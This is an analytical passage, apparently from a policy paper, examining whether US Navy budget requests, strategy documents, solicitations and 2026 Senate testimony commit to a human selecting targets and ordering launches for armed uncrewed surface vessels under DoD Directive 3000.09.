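| A person selects every target | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A person can stop every attack | Allowed only if someone can abort the missile | Allowed only with a working link | Allowed only with a working link |
| People exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Allowed | Allowed within suitable limits | Allowed within suitable limits |

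The first two promises are stricter than the directive, but only the second would keep a vessel semi-autonomous. The fourth repeats the directive's standard.

### The fiscal 2020 budget request

In its fiscal 2020 budget request, the U.S. Navy wrote that its medium and large vessels would at first be capable of "semi-autonomous operation, with operators in-the-loop or on-the-loop". The quoted phrase does not mention weapons, though it could be read as referring to missiles because the large vessel's first missions were to be attacks on ships and strikes on other targets.

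The sentence more likely describes how sailors would run the vessels, because it covers both types and the medium vessel was to start with surveillance and electronic warfare equipment. It also describes what the vessels would be capable of without limiting what they may do, and the word "initially" left the Navy free to add more autonomy later.

If the sentence were about weapons, it would not match the directive's terms. The Navy put "on the loop" control under "semi-autonomous operation", but the directive classes a weapon controlled that way as autonomous. If the Navy had meant the large vessel's anti-ship missiles, it would have been describing a weapon that needed senior approval, because seeking out ships to attack is not one of the defensive uses the directive exempts.

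The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes later Navy budget requests on where the vessels would sail and with which ships. In its fiscal 2025 request, the Navy wrote that the large vessel would "team with individual manned combatants or augment battle groups". In its fiscal 2026 request, it wrote that the successor craft could sail with carrier and surface groups "as well as independently". An officer ashore could still select targets for a vessel sailing alone, but only over a long-distance link that an enemy would try to jam.

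### The Unmanned Campaign Framework

The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021), the Navy and Marine Corps strategy for uncrewed systems, contains no rule on weapons release. It commits the department to following "DOD policy" but never names Directive 3000.09, and its discussion of law, policy and ethics takes up one page.

The framework calls "the continued exercise of appropriate levels of human judgment" an "enduring central tenet" of how the Navy will use these systems. This wording is almost identical to the directive's standard, so it adds no new limit. The framework also states that humans remain responsible for complying with the law of war, which assigns responsibility for an attack but doesn't require a person to order it.

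The next lines point toward more autonomy. The Navy expected that "some degree of autonomy will be delegated to these systems to make determinations", and it explicitly included weapon systems. It probably used "determinations" loosely, since the same sentence covers search and rescue. A reader could still take the passage as a forecast of weapons that choose their own targets, because the 2012 directive, then in force, used "determination" in its definition of target selection.

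The framework left for later the question of how far an uncrewed system may operate autonomously, listing the need to detail this among the actions the department "should" take into account. It also named conditions that make autonomy critical, including unreliable communications and a need to adapt "at machine speed". Under those conditions, the Navy would find it hardest to keep a promise that a person will order every launch.

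Firmer rules may exist but be classified. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy, Marine Corps Release Unmanned Campaign Plan*, the full plan consists of the public framework and a classified plan of actions and milestones. Classified rules could bind the fleet, but outsiders could not check whether a vessel's design followed them.

Two days after the date on the framework, Navy officials called autonomy "the linchpin" of the future fleet in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). They also said technical authorities would approve engineering standards for the new vessels and take part in milestone reviews. Those approvals could help ensure that a launcher responds only to valid commands, but they do not replace the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

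### From an exercise to a question about terms

The Navy announced that a human operator ashore made the engagement decisions in the 2023 Devil Ray exercise. This is its clearest public statement about who decided to fire, and it is more specific than anything in the framework, but it describes only one exercise and makes no commitment about future ones.

By 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee was concerned that the Navy had no uniform definitions for its uncrewed vessels. In a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the committee warned that this could create ambiguity over liability and negligence. It told the Secretary of the Navy to explain by February 2025 how the Navy used "unmanned", "robotic", "remotely operated" and "autonomous", and how its vessels would comply with US and international law.

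The committee asked for a briefing, which the Navy did not have to publish. The four terms describe vessels rather than weapons, so even precise definitions might not settle whether a missile ship is semi-autonomous under the directive.

### The solicitations of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the Navy sought proposals for the Modular Attack Surface Craft and asked for expertise in shipbuilding, autonomy and "perception systems". Its press release on the solicitation listed anti-ship and strike warfare among the craft's missions. In the passages of both documents that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, the Navy does not say who would select a target or order a launch.

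The Navy has since canceled that competition. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that the service had replaced it with a "Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems". Rebecca Gassler heads the Navy's purchases of robotic and autonomous systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of surface warfare, sets requirements for the vessels. The Navy now plans to buy from companies whose vessels pass trials at sea, and wants the first vessels in fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop (2026) described such craft as able to carry out certain military operations "with little to no human input", though this is the outlet's wording, not a Navy classification.

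The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems (FoS) program* (2026), the notice inviting proposals, begins with an "autonomy and vessel performance test", which a vessel could presumably pass without carrying a weapon. The notice refers bidders to a separate statement of work, a test plan and a document on payload interfaces. If the Navy requires the vessel to block any launch that a person has not ordered, bidders would expect to find that requirement in those attachments.

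The rule might instead be written for the weapon. Trinque said at the hearing that the Navy would write "relatively modest" requirements for the vessels and potentially much more demanding ones for the equipment in their containers. For each mission, it would add an annex specifying what goes in the container. An annex for a missile container could set out who selects targets, who may order a launch and what the launcher does when the link fails.

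Under this division, a shipbuilder could meet every requirement for the hull, and a missile company every requirement for the container, without either having to show that the combination responds to the right person's commands. Trinque said containers would share a standard connection for power, cooling water and data. The directive applies to the combined weapon system, so the Navy would have to test launch commands across that data connection with the actual container aboard.

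Some vessels in the new family will not raise the question of who releases weapons. Washington Technology's *Navy teases next step in key drone boat program* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy announced an upcoming request for larger "logistics support" vessels that can carry containers. Such a vessel falls outside the directive unless the Navy plans to load missile containers on it.

### The April 2026 testimony

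The two officials came closest to promising human control when Trinque testified that "manned platforms will ensure command and control" of the uncrewed vessels in the hardest combat conditions (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, hearing transcript, 2026).

Command and control is broader than target selection. A destroyer's crew could exercise it by choosing every target, by supervising a weapon that chooses its own, or by sending a vessel into an area with orders to attack a type of ship. The system would be semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the other two. Gassler and Trinque also said in their written statement that the arrangement was meant to keep an enemy from diluting the vessels' contribution. That reason concerns the vessels' usefulness under attack and doesn't limit what they may do on their own.

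Trinque added at the hearing that the Navy's approach would use "local autonomy without sacrificing the accountability or clear direction" of command at sea. This remark is not in the written statement, and it goes further on responsibility because it implies that some commander will answer for what a vessel does. But a commander can be accountable for a weapon that selects its own targets, and the directive already requires appropriate human judgment over such weapons.

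The words "human", "loop", "judgment" and "directive" do not appear in the transcript. The senators asked mainly about money, the number of vessels and the health of the industry, and none asked who would fire the missiles. They may have asked in private. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said that the committee had held at least two classified hearings on uncrewed systems in the previous couple of months, though most of the discussion was about aircraft.

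### Small armed boats

The Navy's 2021 framework describes one small armed vessel, the Marine Corps' Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, as an "autonomous platform for the launch of loitering munitions" against targets at sea. "Autonomous" here describes the boat. The framework does not specify whether a Marine or the munitions would select each target, so the weapon's class under Directive 3000.09 is unclear.

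Gassler told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Navy's original small boats were mostly for "one way attack", in which the boat destroys itself when it strikes. She did not say whether a sailor or software would select the target. The Navy now wants small boats to carry a wider variety of payloads.

She testified that the Navy was "no longer experimenting" with robotic and autonomous systems and was fielding them. It had ordered more vessels from two companies for current operations in the preceding two months and received some within a week. She did not say whether any of them carried weapons. If any did, and their software could select ships to attack, the Navy would have needed senior approval before using them in operations, however quickly they arrived.

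### Which person gives the order

A promise that "a human" will order each launch would not specify which human. Gassler and Trinque wrote that the Navy was exploring contractor-operated vessels, owned by either the government or the contractor. By the time of the hearing, the Navy had already awarded or extended three contracts for such vessels.

The 2023 directive's definition of an operator does not require the person to be in the military. Under a literal reading, a weapon could still count as semi-autonomous if a contractor chose its target, but that would raise difficult questions under the law of war about civilians taking part in combat. Nothing in the testimony indicates that the Navy wants contractors to fire weapons, and Trinque stressed that the vessels need "trained professional sailors".

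The Navy could remove the doubt by stating that only a military commander, or a service member acting on that commander's orders, may select targets and release weapons. A contractor could then steer the vessel and maintain its engines while a destroyer's crew controlled the missiles. The vessel would need separate controls for the two jobs, and the contractor's console would have to be unable to send a launch command.

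### What force the statements have

None of these statements binds the fleet as an order would. A budget request justifies one year's funding, and the next can describe the vessels differently. The framework opens with messages from an acting Secretary of the Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps, which gives it weight. But the Chief of Naval Operations described the campaign plan as "a living, iterative document", and any successor can revise it or let it lapse.

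Testimony puts officials on record, and senators can quote it back to them. But Trinque and Gassler decide what the Navy asks for and what it buys, and other officers will command the vessels in combat. Trinque's post usually lasts two years. A later director could favor vessels that select their own targets without contradicting anything he told the subcommittee.

The framework's one clear commitment is to appropriate human judgment, and the directive already gives that legal and practical force. The Navy would have to put a stricter promise in another document, such as an order to the fleet or a contract. An order would bind commanders, but a future Navy leader could cancel it. A contract would shape the equipment, for example by requiring the launcher to reject any command that lacks a code from an authorized operator. The Navy could still change the contract, but it would then have to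 alter and retest the launcher.

Vendors' software rights could weaken even a contract requirement. In a June 2024 assessment quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office reported that the Navy planned to use vendors' software on its large vessels, with an option to install its own. Proprietary vendor software had already caused problems with data collection and operations. If the Navy cannot inspect the software that passes commands to a launcher, it has to rely on tests and the vendor's assurance that there is no other way to trigger a launch.

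Congress could provide the most durable rule on who orders a launch. Two sections of the defense act for fiscal 2026 set specific requirements for these vessels, but neither regulates that decision. One requires the propulsion and electrical systems of a medium or large uncrewed vessel to run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without any repair or maintenance before the Navy accepts the vessel. The other barred construction contracts for the first version of the Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy certified that it would be built to operate without systems for a crew.

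The second section does affect how a human launch rule could work. It would have kept the Navy from relying on sailors living aboard to turn a key before each launch, so the order would have had to come over a remote link or before the vessel sailed. The section names a program that the Navy has since canceled, and its wording probably does not cover the replacement.

### Whether the statements cover defensive fire

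None of the 2020 to 2026 statements described above distinguishes between firing a missile at an enemy ship and firing a gun to defend the vessel. If the Navy promised that a person would order every launch or burst of fire, that promise, taken literally, would forbid the automatic gun in Case D and the automatic interceptors in Case E. The 2023 directive permits both, usually without senior approval.

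A blanket promise could therefore leave a destroyer's crew unprotected in the few seconds before a missile arrives. Officers would also be tempted to ignore the promise in an emergency, which would weaken it for offensive weapons too. The Navy would do better to promise that a person will select every target of an offensive missile and to state separately when defensive weapons may fire automatically.

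At the April hearing, Gassler described defense against enemy drones and boats as "integrated sensing, decision making, and response at speed". She was speaking of defenses for ships and bases generally and did not say whether people or software would make the decisions. Given her emphasis on speed, the Navy would probably not commit to having a person approve every defensive shot.

### No published class for an armed vessel

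The Navy does not appear to have publicly stated which of the directive's classes any armed uncrewed surface vessel belongs to. The phrase "semi-autonomous operation" in the budget request comes closest, but like the "autonomous" label on the Marine Corps boat, it most likely describes the platform. The Devil Ray announcement covers the decisions in one exercise and does not state the boat's class.

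The Navy could publish a class for each combination of vessel and weapon without disclosing how the software recognizes a target. The Pentagon did something similar when it confirmed to the New York Times that the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile was semi-autonomous. For a vessel with several weapons, a useful statement would give the class of each weapon, list any autonomous modes, and name the exemption or approval the Navy relies on.
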